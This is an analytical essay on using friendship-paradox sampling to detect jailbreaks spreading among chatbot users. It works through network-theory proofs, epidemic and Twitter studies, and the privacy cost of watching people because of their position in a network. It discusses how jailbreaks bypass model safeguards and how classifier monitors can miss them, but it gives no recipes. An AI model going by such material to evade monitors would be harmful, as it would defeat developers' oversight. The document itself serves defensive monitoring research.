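# Friendship-paradox sampling for early detection of spreading jailbreaks, and its privacy limits

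## The proposal and the five claims it rests on

Friendship-paradox sampling is a method for choosing whom to watch when something is spreading through a population and nobody can watch everyone closely. The observer picks people at random, then watches one contact of each instead. The method relies on the friendship paradox, the fact that people's contacts have, on average, more contacts than people in general do. An older theoretical paper had suggested vaccinating contacts chosen this way. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, proposed watching them as an early-warning system for epidemics and tried it on a flu outbreak. The proposal discussed here would apply the method to the users of an AI chatbot, so that the developer notices sooner when they are sharing a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging input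 that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse.

Suppose a developer's chatbot has 100 million users. That is realistic for a deployed model, meaning one that the public or paying customers can use. The AI company Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) put the users of one of its models in the hundreds of millions. Now suppose one user happens to find a jailbreak that gets working malware out of the chatbot and sends it to two friends. They try it, it works, and they send it on. The developer runs a cheap automated check on every conversation, but the check misses this jailbreak. Closer study by a human analyst or a second large model would catch it, but that is expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) says that having a second language model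 check each step of an AI agent's work adds so much cost and delay that it is often impractical. If the developer can afford close study of only 10,000 users, it has to decide which ones to study.

Under the proposal, the developer draws a random sample of 10,000, looks up each member's contacts, picks one contact per member at random, and studies those contacts instead of the original sample.

### What spreads, and through what

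Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines a jailbreak slightly more widely, as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. Those safeguards include the model's own training and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The difference in definition rarely matters for how a jailbreak spreads, which depends on whether other people can use it. Some jailbreaks are single-use. A user might spend an evening coaxing the model towards one answer, and the transcript won't help someone who wants a different one. A reusable jailbreak gives other people a method they can apply to their own requests.

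Developers usually draw a slightly different distinction. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets the model to do something that is probably harmless, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A narrow jailbreak can still be reusable if many people want the same narrow thing. Two of the four scales in a draft severity rating that Anthropic published soon afterwards are more relevant. "Ease of weaponization" measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the recipe into a working attack. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the recipe, and a recipe that is already public gets the highest score. Early warning is most useful for a jailbreak that scores high on ease and is still becoming more discoverable, because once the recipe is public, the developer can read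 it too.

People reword jailbreaks when they pass them on, so a developer that counted every wording separately would see one common jailbreak as a hundred rare ones. The unit to count is therefore the *technique*, meaning one jailbreak together with its reworded variants.

A technique moves through a network of nodes (here, people) and links (ties between pairs of them). *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, a review of the field by Lee and Jo (2026), defines a node's degree as the number of links it has. The *user graph* is the network of a model's users and the ties between them. The *control group* is a random sample of users, and the *sensor group* is made by picking one random contact of each control member.

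A small example shows why the two groups differ. Suppose Ana is linked to four other users, who have no other links. Picking one of the five at random selects Ana one time in five. Picking a user at random and then moving to one of that user's contacts at random selects Ana four times in five, because she is the only contact of the other four. The average degree of the selected user is 1.6 under random picking and 3.4 under contact picking.

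Public-health agencies also have limited attention, and one way they deal with this is sentinel surveillance. Rather than try to count every case of a disease, they collect frequent, detailed reports from a few chosen clinics, hospitals or laboratories, and treat a rise there as a sign of what is happening elsewhere. A sensor group works the same way, with people in place of clinics. Because it is deliberately unrepresentative, it is a poor guide to how many users have a technique, which is one reason to monitor the control group as well. Another is that comparing the two groups can help show whether the technique is spreading from user to user. If it is moving along links, it should appear among the sensors first, whereas if users keep discovering it independently, it should appear at about the same rate in both groups (assuming that sensors use the model about as much as other people do).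 The *lead time* is the interval between the technique's appearance in the sensor group and its appearance in the control group.

All this assumes that the technique spreads by *contagion*, from person to person along links. It might instead spread by *broadcast*, from one source to many people at once, regardless of their links. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in a post on X. Anthropic disputed that the post showed a jailbreak, but if it had contained a working recipe, everyone who read it, including Ana and her friends, would have had the recipe at once. Real cases may well mix the two, as when a few people read a public post and forward it to colleagues.

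### The argument

With those terms in hand, the case for the proposal has five premises:

1. The contacts of randomly chosen users are better connected than those users.
2. Better-connected people meet a spreading thing sooner.
3. Jailbreaks spread by contagion, along links the developer can see.
4. Watching the sensor group gives the developer useful time beyond what its other methods give.
5. Watching people because of their position in a network is acceptable.

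The conclusion is that the developer should spend some of its close scrutiny on a sensor group.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that sensors will tend to encounter a jailbreak before the average user does. Premise 4 adds that this head start is long enough to matter and that the developer does not already have something better. If a trial showed premise 4 to be true, the developer would no longer need the first three, since the method would work whatever the reason. Without a trial, the only reason to expect a head start is the mechanism that premises 1 to 3 describe, and if any part of that mechanism fails, there is no reason to expect one.

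Premise 1 is the safest, but it can fail. If the only ties a developer can see join couples who share a two-person subscription, everyone with a link has exactly one, and the contact of a random user is just another random user. Lee and Jo give the general condition: the advantage vanishes when every link joins two people of equal degree.

For premise 2, Christakis and Fowler reason that people near the centre of a network are fewer steps away from everyone else, so something that starts at a random point and travels link by link should reach them early. (People with many links tend to be central, but not always.) But premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013), in *Friendship Paradox Redux*, point out that someone who receives a surplus of messages is less likely to see any particular one, and they conclude that network structure alone is not enough to build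 a reliable application of the paradox to social contagion. The developer also has a problem that flu researchers mostly do not, because it can detect a user's exposure to a jailbreak only if the user types one in. If a well-connected person reads the recipe but never tries it, no conversation with the model will show that they saw it.

Premise 3 makes two claims, and either could be false. If a technique spreads by broadcast, sensors get no head start from their links, though they might still get one from being the sort of people who read the right forums. If it spreads by contagion in private group chats, but the developer can see only which accounts belong to the same company, the developer will end up watching people who are well connected at work but may not be well connected in the group chats. The second claim can hold even if the links in the user graph don't carry the jailbreak,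 as long as people with many of those links also tend to have many of the links that do. Christakis and Fowler were explicit that the friendships they recorded need not be the paths the flu took. They treated being named as a friend as a proxy for a person's place in a larger network that nobody could observe.

Premise 4 faces the most competition. Separate monitors that check a model's inputs and outputs are now standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage version, in which a detector that needs very little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a more powerful one. Where that works, the developer catches the first user of a technique, and no choice of sample can detect it earlier. Sensors could still help with techniques that the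 first detector misses, since those never reach the second. But developers have other ways to cover that gap. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), for instance, combines a detector that keeps learning with a separate method for spotting jailbreaks unlike any seen before. Developers also learn of techniques from outsiders. Amazon researchers reported the one that Anthropic trained a new classifier to block in June 2026, and the company has since invited security researchers to submit more.

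How useful a head start is depends heavily on how fast the technique spreads. If a developer closely studies 10,000 of its 100 million users, chosen at random, it should expect to find its first case when about 10,000 people have the technique. Suppose it instead studies 10,000 sensors, who are three times as likely as other users to have the technique at that stage (the factor of three is made up). It should then find its first case when about 3,300 people have it. Growing from 3,300 to 10,000 takes about 1.6 doublings, so the lead time is 11 days if the number of users doubles every week, but only about an hour and a half if it doubles every hour. Anthropic had its new classifier ready less than three weeks after the US government acted on the Amazon report. That is fast, but when a fix takes that long, an hour and a half of warning is worth almost nothing. The calculation also assumes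 that analysts recognise the technique when they see it, and sampling doesn't tell them what to look for.

Premise 5 is a moral claim, so evidence for the other four cannot establish it. In the toy network, random sampling gives each of the five people a 20 percent chance of being monitored. Contact sampling gives Ana an 80 percent chance and each of her friends 5 percent. Ana has done nothing suspicious and may not use the chatbot much. The developer singles her out because other people know her. If that is an unacceptable reason to read someone's conversations, the developer should not use the method, however well it works.

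### Precedents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal or trial of friendship-paradox sampling against AI misuse, though developers may be doing something similar without saying so. Lee and Jo's November 2026 review covers applications to outbreak detection, seeding information, polling and the study of misperceived social norms, but none to AI misuse. Language models appear in the review as simulated users of a social network.

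In *Friends as Sensors*, the nearest trial, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) used the method to follow news links rather than jailbreaks on Twitter/X around the 2024 US election. Two other papers borrow from epidemiology but don't choose users by their place in a network. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies disease-surveillance statistics to a database of AI incidents to separate sudden surges from a steady background level, but it relies on media reports, which usually come after the harm. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) looks for population-level patterns in the outputs of deployed models and uses them to judge individual outputs.

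*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models a jailbreak as an infection that passes between AI agents as they chat. Exposed agents have some probability of infection, and infected agents have some probability of recovery. However, the carriers are programs rather than people, and each agent talks to exactly one other in every round. All agents are therefore equally connected within a round, so the friendship paradox has no effect there.

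The case for the proposal therefore has to draw on other fields: network theory for premise 1, experiments on flu and social media for premise 2, and for the rest, what is known about how jailbreaks spread, what developers can see and what users will accept. Christakis and Fowler did suggest in their 2010 paper that the method could extend to informational and behavioural contagions, but that paper tested it only on flu.

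## What the friendship paradox says, and what it does not

Premise 1 is that the contacts of randomly chosen users are better connected than those users. In a 1991 paper, *Why your friends have more friends than you do*, the sociologist Scott Feld explained why this should be true. According to Lee and Jo, his evidence came from an old survey of friendships among girls at an American high school. Of the 146 girls with at least one mutual friend, 80 had fewer friends than their friends had on average, and 41 had more. But Feld's central result is arithmetic and makes no assumption about why people become friends, so it applies to any network in which ties run both ways.

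### Following a random link

If we joined every user's contact list into one, keeping repeated names, a user with k links (degree k) would appear k times. That user would therefore add k × k to the total of the degrees on the list. The total is the sum of everyone's squared degree, and the number of names is the sum of everyone's degree. Dividing the total by the number of names gives the average degree on the list, which is also the expected degree of the person at the end of a randomly chosen link. We call this average the random-link mean.

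Feld's formula takes one more step. The variance of a set of numbers (the usual measure of how spread out they are) equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. So the average squared degree is the mean degree squared, plus the variance, and dividing that by the mean degree gives:

random-link mean = mean degree + (variance of degree ÷ mean degree)

A variance is never negative, so the random-link mean is never below the mean degree, and the two are equal only when everyone has the same number of links.

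In the five-person network where Ana has four links and her friends have one each, the mean degree is 1.6 and the variance is 1.44. The random-link mean is therefore 1.6 + 1.44 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5. Counting names gives the same answer. The long list has eight names, Ana's four times and each friend's once, so the mean is (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.5.

The formula also shows that the effect is large when the number of contacts varies widely from person to person. If links form at random, the variance is about equal to the mean, and the gain is a single link. If people averaged 100 contacts, their contacts would average 101, a difference too small to be useful for early warning. Real social networks are usually far more unequal. On Facebook in May 2011, according to Lee and Jo's review, the mean degree was about 190 and the random-link mean about 635, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 290.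 Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020), in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*, compared this kind of theory with measurements on many real networks and found remarkably good agreement.

### Picking one contact per person

Sensor sampling differs slightly in that it takes only one contact from each control member, so a user with two contacts influences who ends up in the sensor group as much as a user with two thousand. The expected degree of the chosen contact is the random-contact mean, which is the 3.4 found earlier for Ana's network. This mean is higher than the random-link mean because Ana makes up only half of the long list of names but is chosen in four picks out of five.

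Feld's formula does not cover this case, but the random-contact mean must also be at least as high as the mean degree. The short proof starts with one link, between a person with *a* links and a person with *b* links.

1. To get the random-contact mean, average the degrees of each person's contacts, add up those averages over everyone, and divide by the number of people.
2. In the average for the person with a links, this contact contributes b ÷ a. In the average for the person with b links, the contribution is a ÷ b.
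3. The two contributions add up to 2 + (a − b)² ÷ (a × b), which is at least 2, and exactly 2 only when a and b are equal.
4. Summed over every link, the contributions therefore come to at least twice the number of links.
5. Twice the number of links, divided by the number of people, is the mean degree.

So the random-contact mean exceeds the mean degree unless every link joins two people of equal degree. Step 3 also gives the size of the gain. Each of Ana's four links contributes (4 − 1)² ÷ 4, or 2.25, on top of the 2. Together they add 9, or 1.8 for each of the five people, which is the difference between the mean degree of 1.6 and the random-contact mean of 3.4. Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2021) give this proof in *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* and note that several people found the result independently, two of them in an online comment on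 a newspaper article.

Both results leave out users who have no links, and a chatbot may well have many users with no ties its developer can see. These users can be in the control group, but they have no contacts to add to the sensor group and can't become sensors themselves. The sensor group will therefore miss any technique that circulates only among them.

The gain from the one-contact method varies widely between networks. Lee and Jo describe a test by Lattanzi and Singer on eight networks, most of them online. The contacts had about 2.5 times as many links as the people first picked in a network of computer-science co-authors, and about 150 times as many on YouTube. The gain was much smaller in a study of 176 communities in rural Honduras, where villagers had 6.89 friends on average and those friends had 8.40, about a fifth more. Lee and Jo add that it is unclear which of the two means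 the 8.40 represents. Premise 1 holds whether contacts have a fifth more links or 150 times as many, so a developer who knows only that it is true can infer very little about how much the method would help.

### Which of the two means is larger

The random-link mean depends only on how many links each person has, while the random-contact mean also depends on who is linked to whom. Swapping links so that the best-connected people attach to the least connected, without changing how many links anyone has, raises the random-contact mean but leaves the random-link mean unchanged.

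Kumar and colleagues found that which mean is larger depends on a single number, which they named *inversity*. It is the correlation, over every link counted in both directions, between the degree of the person at one end and one divided by the degree of the person at the other. The random-contact mean is larger when inversity is positive, and the random-link mean is larger when it is negative. Positive inversity means, roughly, that hubs link to people with few other links, as Ana does.

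Inversity is easily confused with the reverse of assortativity, the tendency of people to link to others of similar degree. But Kumar and colleagues generated networks in which inversity and assortativity had the same sign, so assortativity, measured in the standard way across links, cannot show whether the random-link mean or the random-contact mean is larger. *Two variants of the friendship paradox* (Lee, 2025) gives a rule that is equivalent to the one based on inversity and easier to picture. The random-link mean is larger if people with higher degree tend to have contacts with higher average degree, and the random-contact mean is larger if they tend to have contacts with lower average degree.

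| Network | Mean degree | Random-link mean | Random-contact mean | Inversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and her four friends | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | positive |
| A neutral five-person example from Lee | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | zero |
| An example from Lee in which hubs tend to link to hubs | 2.33 | 2.57 | 2.5 | negative |
| Companies of 10 and of 100, everyone linked to all colleagues | 54 | 91.5 | 54 | negative |

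The last row is a made-up case, but it should worry a developer that can see only shared company subscriptions and so counts everyone in a company as linked to everyone else there. Half the users work in companies of 10 and have nine links each, while the other half work in companies of 100 and have 99 each. Although some users have 11 times as many links as others, a random colleague of any user has exactly as many links as that user, so sensor sampling gains nothing. Lee and Jo mention this kind of network as a curiosity because hardly any real social network consists of separate groups in which everybody knows everybody, but a graph built from company subscriptions would consist of exactly such groups.

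Kumar and colleagues give a sampling method for each mean, so a developer could get the random-link mean instead. Taking one random contact of each chosen person gives the random-contact mean, while including each of that person's contacts with the same fixed probability gives the random-link mean. In the company example, the second method would raise the average degree from 54 to 91.5, but only by picking more people from large companies, and it is hard to see why they would hear about a jailbreak first.

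The choice between recipes can matter a good deal in real networks. In the Twitter data that Kumar and colleagues examined, the random-contact mean was almost twice the random-link mean, while on the photo-sharing site Flickr the ratio was roughly reversed. The result also depends on what counts as a node. Kumar and colleagues also analysed ties in 75 villages in southern India, where inversity was negative in most villages when the nodes were individuals but mostly positive when they were households, even though the household ties were just the individual ties added together. A developer would also have to choose whether to treat accounts, people or organisations as nodes, and the better recipe for one might be the worse recipe for another.

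### What an average can hide

Everything so far concerns averages, which a few enormous hubs can raise without affecting most of the sample. The colloquial version of the paradox, "your friends have more friends than you do", is about individuals, and it can't be true of everyone, because the best-connected person has no better-connected contacts. It can be true of everyone but one person, as in Ana's network, or of only a minority. In a network of Californian roads that Kumar and colleagues examined, only 37 per cent of the nodes had fewer links than their neighbours had on average.

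The paradox is much stronger in social networks than in road networks. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) reports that a stricter claim, that most of a person's friends have more friends than that person does, holds for 70 to 90 per cent of nodes in various real social networks. On Facebook, by Lee and Jo's account, 92.7 per cent of users had fewer friends than their friends had on average, and 83.6 per cent had fewer than their median friend, the one in the middle when friends are ranked by number of friends. So hubs do not account for the whole effect there. Among users with up to about 120 friends, however, a friend most often had the same number of friends as the user. Many of a developer's sensors would therefore be ordinary people who resemble the users who led to them.

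Contact sampling can also pick the same hub repeatedly, so 10,000 control members may yield noticeably fewer than 10,000 different sensors.

### Closest contacts

The proofs assume that the contact is chosen at random. The effect can disappear if the contact is instead the one each person talks to most.

Bagrow, Danforth and Mitchell (2017), in *Which friends are more popular than you?*, studied about 90,000 mobile phone subscribers in a western European country over nine months. They counted how many different people each subscriber called or texted, and ranked those people by how often the subscriber contacted them. The ordinary paradox held for 76.8 per cent of subscribers, who had fewer contacts than their contacts had on average. But subscribers averaged 166.3 contacts, while the people they contacted most averaged only 154.2, and just 48 per cent of subscribers had fewer contacts than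 their most frequent contact. The better-connected contacts tended to be people the subscriber contacted less often. One plausible reason is that a person with many contacts has less time for each.

Part of the reversal may arise because the researchers kept only subscribers who were heavy phone users, which probably raised the subscribers' own contact counts, and did not apply that filter to the contacts. The filter would not explain why contacts further down the ranking were better connected, though. The same pattern appeared on Twitter, where the median follower count of a user's fifteenth most-mentioned account was about ten times as high as that of the most-mentioned account.

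For a developer, this means the strongest visible tie is the wrong one to follow. A user graph that included only users who share conversations every day, and left out those who did so once, would lose many of the weak ties that produce most of the gain.

### Ties that run one way

On many platforms, ties have a direction: when one person follows another, information flows from the followed account to the follower. Each user has two degrees, the number of accounts they follow and the number that follow them, so the paradox splits into four claims. In *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020) worked out when each claim holds for accounts reached by a random link.

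Two of them hold in every such network. Followed accounts have at least as many followers as the average account, and followers follow at least as many accounts as the average account. Each is Feld's formula applied to one of the two degrees. The other two claims are that followed accounts follow more accounts than average, and that followers have more followers than average. These hold only if people who follow many accounts also tend to have many followers.

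Early warning depends on watching accounts that follow many others. To select for such accounts, the sensor method should pick random users and then watch some of their followers. Watching accounts that the random users follow instead ensures only that the watched accounts have followers. A celebrity with ten million followers who follows nobody could easily be picked this way, but would receive nothing from other accounts.

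On Twitter in 2009 the distinction made little difference. *Friendship Paradox Redux* tested all four claims on 5.8 million users and found that each held for at least 98 per cent of them. A typical followed account itself followed about ten times as many accounts as the user did. A developer could not count on similar results elsewhere, especially as the guarantees of Alipourfard and colleagues apply to links picked at random. If one contact is picked at random for each person instead, even the guaranteed claims can fail. Suppose ten people each follow the same twenty news accounts, and each news account follows one of those people back, so that every person has two followers. Each news account has ten followers, and the average across all thirty accounts is 7.3. Suppose a developer picks an account at random, and then picks at random one account that it follows. A third of the time, the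 first account is a person and the second is a news account with ten followers. The other two-thirds of the time, the first is a news account and the second is a person with two. The second account therefore has 4.7 followers on average, fewer than the 7.3 of an account picked at random. The example is contrived, but it shows that the proof for two-way ties doesn't carry over to one-way follows.

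### Traits other than the number of links

A developer doesn't ultimately care how many links its sensors have. It cares whether they type jailbreaks into the model. The *generalized friendship paradox* concerns traits like this one. It is the claim that people's contacts have more of some trait than people in general do, where the trait can be any number attached to a person, or a yes-or-no fact counted as 1 or 0. Unlike the original, it isn't always true. For a person reached by a random link, Lee and Jo give the formula:

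average trait at the end of a random link = average trait + (covariance of degree and trait ÷ mean degree)

The covariance is positive if the trait tends to rise with degree, negative if it tends to fall, and zero if it does neither. Suppose 1 per cent of users ever try a jailbreak. If trying one is unrelated to how many links a person has, about 1 per cent of the people reached this way will have tried one, however well connected they are. If the people who try jailbreaks tend to have few links, the figure will be lower. In *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024) report that the generalized paradox fails about half the time when they assign traits to people at random.

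This doesn't rule out the proposal, because the trait that matters for early warning is having *already* used a particular technique, say within its first week. Early use could rise with degree even if ever using the technique does not, provided well-connected people get it sooner. The generalized paradox would then appear early on as an exposure ratio above one and fade as everyone else caught up. Any reason to expect this pattern has to come from premise 2, since premise 1 supplies none.

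With one random contact per person, the condition is stricter still. A person's chance of being picked as the contact has to rise with the trait, and that chance is not the same as degree. Relative to the average user's chance, it equals the sum, over the person's contacts, of one divided by each contact's degree. Ana scores 4 because she is the only contact of each of her four friends, while each friend scores a quarter.

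Suppose 51 hobbyists trade jailbreaks and are all linked to one another and to nobody else. Each has 50 links, which might be five times the average for the chatbot's users. Each also scores 1, because all 50 contacts also have 50 links. So sensor sampling picks them no more often than random sampling would, even though they are well connected and use jailbreaks constantly.

Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2023), in *Node-based generalized friendship paradox fails*, constructed networks in which a trait's correlation with degree is arbitrarily close to 1, yet randomly picked contacts have less of the trait than average. They also studied Facebook friendships at 100 American institutions, measuring the share of each user's friends who reported the same gender as the user. In nine of these networks, that share rose with degree, yet was lower than average among contacts. Such failures are harder to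 produce when the correlation is stronger, and every network has a level of correlation above which they are impossible. In small random networks, the failures they found by computer search had correlations averaging about 0.25. A developer that measured a weak positive correlation between degree and jailbreak use should therefore not assume that its sensors use jailbreaks more than average.

The limited evidence on behaviour, as opposed to popularity, comes from social media. *Friendship Paradox Redux* found that 88 per cent of Twitter users posted less than the average of the accounts they followed, and that users with more followers posted more. If chatbot use works the same way, sensors would be heavier users than the control group. They would enter more prompts of every kind, including jailbreaks they had thought of themselves. A developer comparing the two groups could therefore mistake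 heavy use for contagion unless it corrected for the number of conversations.

A study by Luceri and colleagues, which Lee and Jo summarise, is more relevant to jailbreaks. It looked at how Twitter users shared web links during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, users' contacts were more likely than the users themselves to share links after being exposed to them by others, but they shared fewer links without prior exposure. If jailbreaks behave like web links, a sensor group would be more useful for detecting a technique that is already spreading than for finding its inventor.

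How central a person is in the network also bears directly on premise 2, and having many links does not guarantee centrality. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) proves that people reached by a random link are more central than average on a wide class of measures that count routes through the network from each person. It proves the same for one random contact per person, but on a narrower set of measures. Lee and Jo also cite a study of friendships in 14 American middle schools. In every school, pupils' friends were on average more central than the pupils themselves by three standard measures. One of these is closeness, which measures how few steps separate a person from everyone else and is the property Christakis and Fowler relied on.

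## Experiments on how much earlier contacts are reached

Premise 2 is that better-connected people are reached sooner by whatever is spreading. Four relevant field studies followed flu at a university, hashtags on Twitter, tweets about a hurricane, and news links on X (formerly Twitter). In all four, the sensor group was ahead of the control group on average, by between about an hour and two weeks. But the three social-media studies are harder to interpret than the flu study, because people who post a lot, or who write what others copy, will look early even if nothing is spreading from contact to contact.

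### Lead times and alarms

Researchers measure lead time in several ways, which can give different results. Suppose a technique reaches three sensors on days 1, 20 and 21, and three controls on days 6, 20 and 22. The lead is five days if we compare the first case in each group, and two days if we compare the average dates. A developer trying to detect a new technique cares mainly about the first case, but the flu, hashtag and hurricane studies all report something closer to the average.

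A lead is useful only if it triggers a response, and Christakis and Fowler described two rules for raising an alarm. A level alarm requires watching only the sensors and goes off when cases among them pass a preset level. A divergence alarm requires watching both groups and goes off when cases are clearly growing faster among the sensors than among the controls. The level alarm is quicker, but a broadcast could set it off as easily as contagion could. The divergence alarm also gives some evidence that cases are spreading along links.

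That extra evidence is slow to gather when cases are rare. If sensors had no advantage, each new case would be equally likely to appear in either of two equal groups, and the first five would all appear among the sensors about 3 per cent of the time. Five cases to none is therefore roughly the smallest difference that could count as statistically significant. In the earlier example, a developer with 10,000 sensors should find its first case when about 3,300 people have the technique, against 10,000 for a random sample, but its fifth only when nearly 17,000 do. If it also watches 10,000 controls, it should by then have found one or two cases among them, which makes the difference between the groups less clear. A developer that waited for the groups to diverge would therefore lose its whole head start and learn only a little more about how the technique was spreading.

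### Flu among students

The flu study is the cleanest of the four tests because people can catch flu without posting anything. In autumn 2009, during the H1N1 pandemic, Christakis and Fowler recruited 319 students at random from the 6,650 undergraduates at Harvard College and asked them to name two or three friends who might like to take part. The friend group consisted of 425 students whom at least one member of the random group had named. With everyone's consent, the researchers collected flu diagnoses from the university health service from 1 September to 31 December. From 23 October they also emailed the students twice a week to ask about symptoms, and counted a fever plus at least two other symptoms as flu.

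Based on diagnoses, the friend group's epidemic was 13.9 days ahead of the random group's (95 per cent confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). Christakis and Fowler had put the lead at 14.7 days in a preprint. Based on the students' own reports, it was only 3.2 days. The researchers also repeated the analysis for each day of the outbreak, using only the data available up to that day. The lead in diagnoses first became significant on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak.

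They also tested premise 2 more directly, by asking whether better-connected students fell ill sooner, whichever group they were in. Each additional time someone named a student as a friend was associated with a diagnosis 5.7 days earlier. Higher betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through a person, was also associated with earlier diagnosis. Students at the top of its range were diagnosed an estimated 16.5 days before those at the bottom, although the confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 28.3 days.

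The study's main weakness is its small number of cases. The health service diagnosed flu in 8 per cent of the sample, or about 60 students. If the rate was the same in both groups, the 13.9-day difference comes from comparing about 34 friends with about 25 controls, and the result on day 16 must rest on a small fraction of those. Repeating the test every day also makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. And because the study covered only one outbreak, it can't show how often the same rule would raise a false alarm.

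The 13.9-day lead in diagnoses is also hard to reconcile with the 3.2-day lead in self-reports. Four times as many students reported flu as received a diagnosis, which favors the smaller estimate, but the self-reports have their own problems. The emails began on day 53, so reports about earlier weeks must have come from a background questionnaire that asked students to look back to 1 September. The estimated peak in self-reported flu fell on day 122, the last day of the study, even though the national epidemic had peaked in late October. This suggests that the curve fitting did not identify a real peak. Diagnoses are flawed too, because they depend on when students visited the health service. If popular students went sooner after falling ill, perhaps because their friends told them to, the diagnoses would exaggerate how much earlier they caught flu.

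The lead time for the same students in the same outbreak differed by a factor of four, depending on what counted as a case. A developer would face a similar choice between counting every conversation that looks somewhat like a jailbreak and counting only those an analyst has confirmed.

### Early, or just active?

In *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (2014), Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, including Christakis and Fowler, tested the method on 2009 data from 40 million Twitter users. They drew five random control samples of 50,000 users each, and matching sensor samples from the accounts those users followed. Then they compared the average dates on which members of the two groups first used each hashtag. For the 32 most widespread hashtags, the sensors were an average of 7.1 days earlier than the controls, and they were later on only two.

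Only 4 per cent of Twitter users had ever used a hashtag, so each control sample of 50,000 was effectively about 2,000 people. The record of tweets was also incomplete. *Friendship Paradox Redux*, which drew on the same collection of 476 million tweets, estimates that the collection contains 20 to 30 per cent of everything posted in the period. A user's first recorded use of a hashtag will therefore often be later than their actual first use, and the error will tend to be larger for people who post rarely.

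That matters because sensors posted more than controls, averaging 154 tweets each compared with 55. Suppose people used a hashtag at random times over 100 days, without getting it from one another. Someone who used it once would do so on day 50, on average, while someone who used it three times would first use it on about day 25. The heavier poster would appear to be 25 days ahead even though the hashtag was not spreading from person to person.

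Garcia-Herranz and colleagues used a shuffling test to separate the two explanations. They kept the record of who had tweeted and how often, reassigned the times at random, and recalculated the lead. Shuffling removes any information about who got the hashtag before whom, but keeps the advantage of posting more. If the real lead is clearly longer than the shuffled leads, posting rates can't account for all of it.

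They ran this test on 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study and went on to more than 20,000 uses. For each one they built a network of everyone who ever used it, sampled controls and sensors from that network, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. Sensors were ahead 79.9 per cent of the time, with leads that varied from 20 days down to a few hours or nothing. The real leads fell outside the shuffled range for 65.4 per cent of the hashtags. (That isn't a whole number out of 24, so it is presumably an average over the repeated samples.)

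Both figures were lower when Garcia-Herranz, Moro Egido and colleagues (2012), in the preprint of the same paper, counted only statistically significant leads. Sensors then led 52.9 per cent of the time, and only 25 per cent of hashtags passed the shuffling test. So between a quarter and two-thirds of these hashtags show a lead that posting rates don't explain, depending on the standard. The hashtags were also a favourable selection, since all of them became popular. And the researchers sampled only people who eventually used the hashtag, so the test shows who comes first among adopters, but a developer watching for a new technique doesn't yet know who will adopt it.

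The hashtag of a one-day charity campaign spread so fast that sensors had practically no lead, and on #health they were behind. But sensors were ahead on #indonesiaunite, which people used in response to the bombing of two hotels in Jakarta. Most of those people could have learned about the bombing from the news. Reactions to news can also spread from person to person, so this isn't a clear counterexample to treating a lead as a sign of contagion, but it shows that a lead alone is weak evidence.

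A result that passes the shuffling test may still not reflect contagion, because the test corrects only for how much people post, and well-connected users may simply take up new topics sooner. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues replied that sensors were more likely than controls to use a hashtag after seeing it from someone they followed, while controls more often brought hashtags in from elsewhere. This is some evidence for contagion, but it is weakened by how many more accounts the sensors followed, an average of 243 against 28 for controls in one comparison. Someone who follows 243 accounts will usually have seen a popular hashtag before using it, whatever prompted them to use it.

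If sensors type jailbreaks into the model sooner only because they use it more, they still give early warning. But the developer could instead watch its heaviest users, whom it can identify from its own logs without knowing who knows whom. A lead that comes entirely from activity therefore doesn't justify sampling contacts.

### When the news comes from outside

*Performance of Social Network Sensors during Hurricane Sandy* (Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the same method to tweets about the 2012 hurricane, which people could also learn about from television, radio and the weather itself. The filtered data contained 4.5 million tweets from 1.4 million users in the United States and Canada. On average, sensors first tweeted about the hurricane 11 hours earlier than controls in samples of 500 people, and 5 hours earlier in samples of 100,000.

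The study's largest lead, 26 hours, came from comparing sensors inside the area the hurricane hit with controls outside it. When the areas were swapped, the sensors lagged behind the controls. Living in the storm's path evidently had more effect on how early people tweeted about it than being well connected did. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be an interest in jailbreaking, so a hobbyist with three contacts may well learn of a new technique before a popular person who isn't interested.

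The hurricane leads did not pass the shuffling test. The real leads were only 60 to 80 per cent as long as the shuffled ones, so posting rates alone could have produced the sensors' whole advantage. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues argue that their version of the test was too harsh. They had only the tweets about the hurricane, and someone who hears about a storm early has more time to tweet about it. Some of the sensors' extra tweets may therefore have resulted from hearing early, but the test treats them all as a cause of appearing early. Their argument seems right, so the study gives little evidence for or against contagion. They also take the result as a sign that news of the hurricane did not spread purely from user to user, as one would expect. For a jailbreak that someone announces to a large audience, the hurricane may be a better model than the flu.

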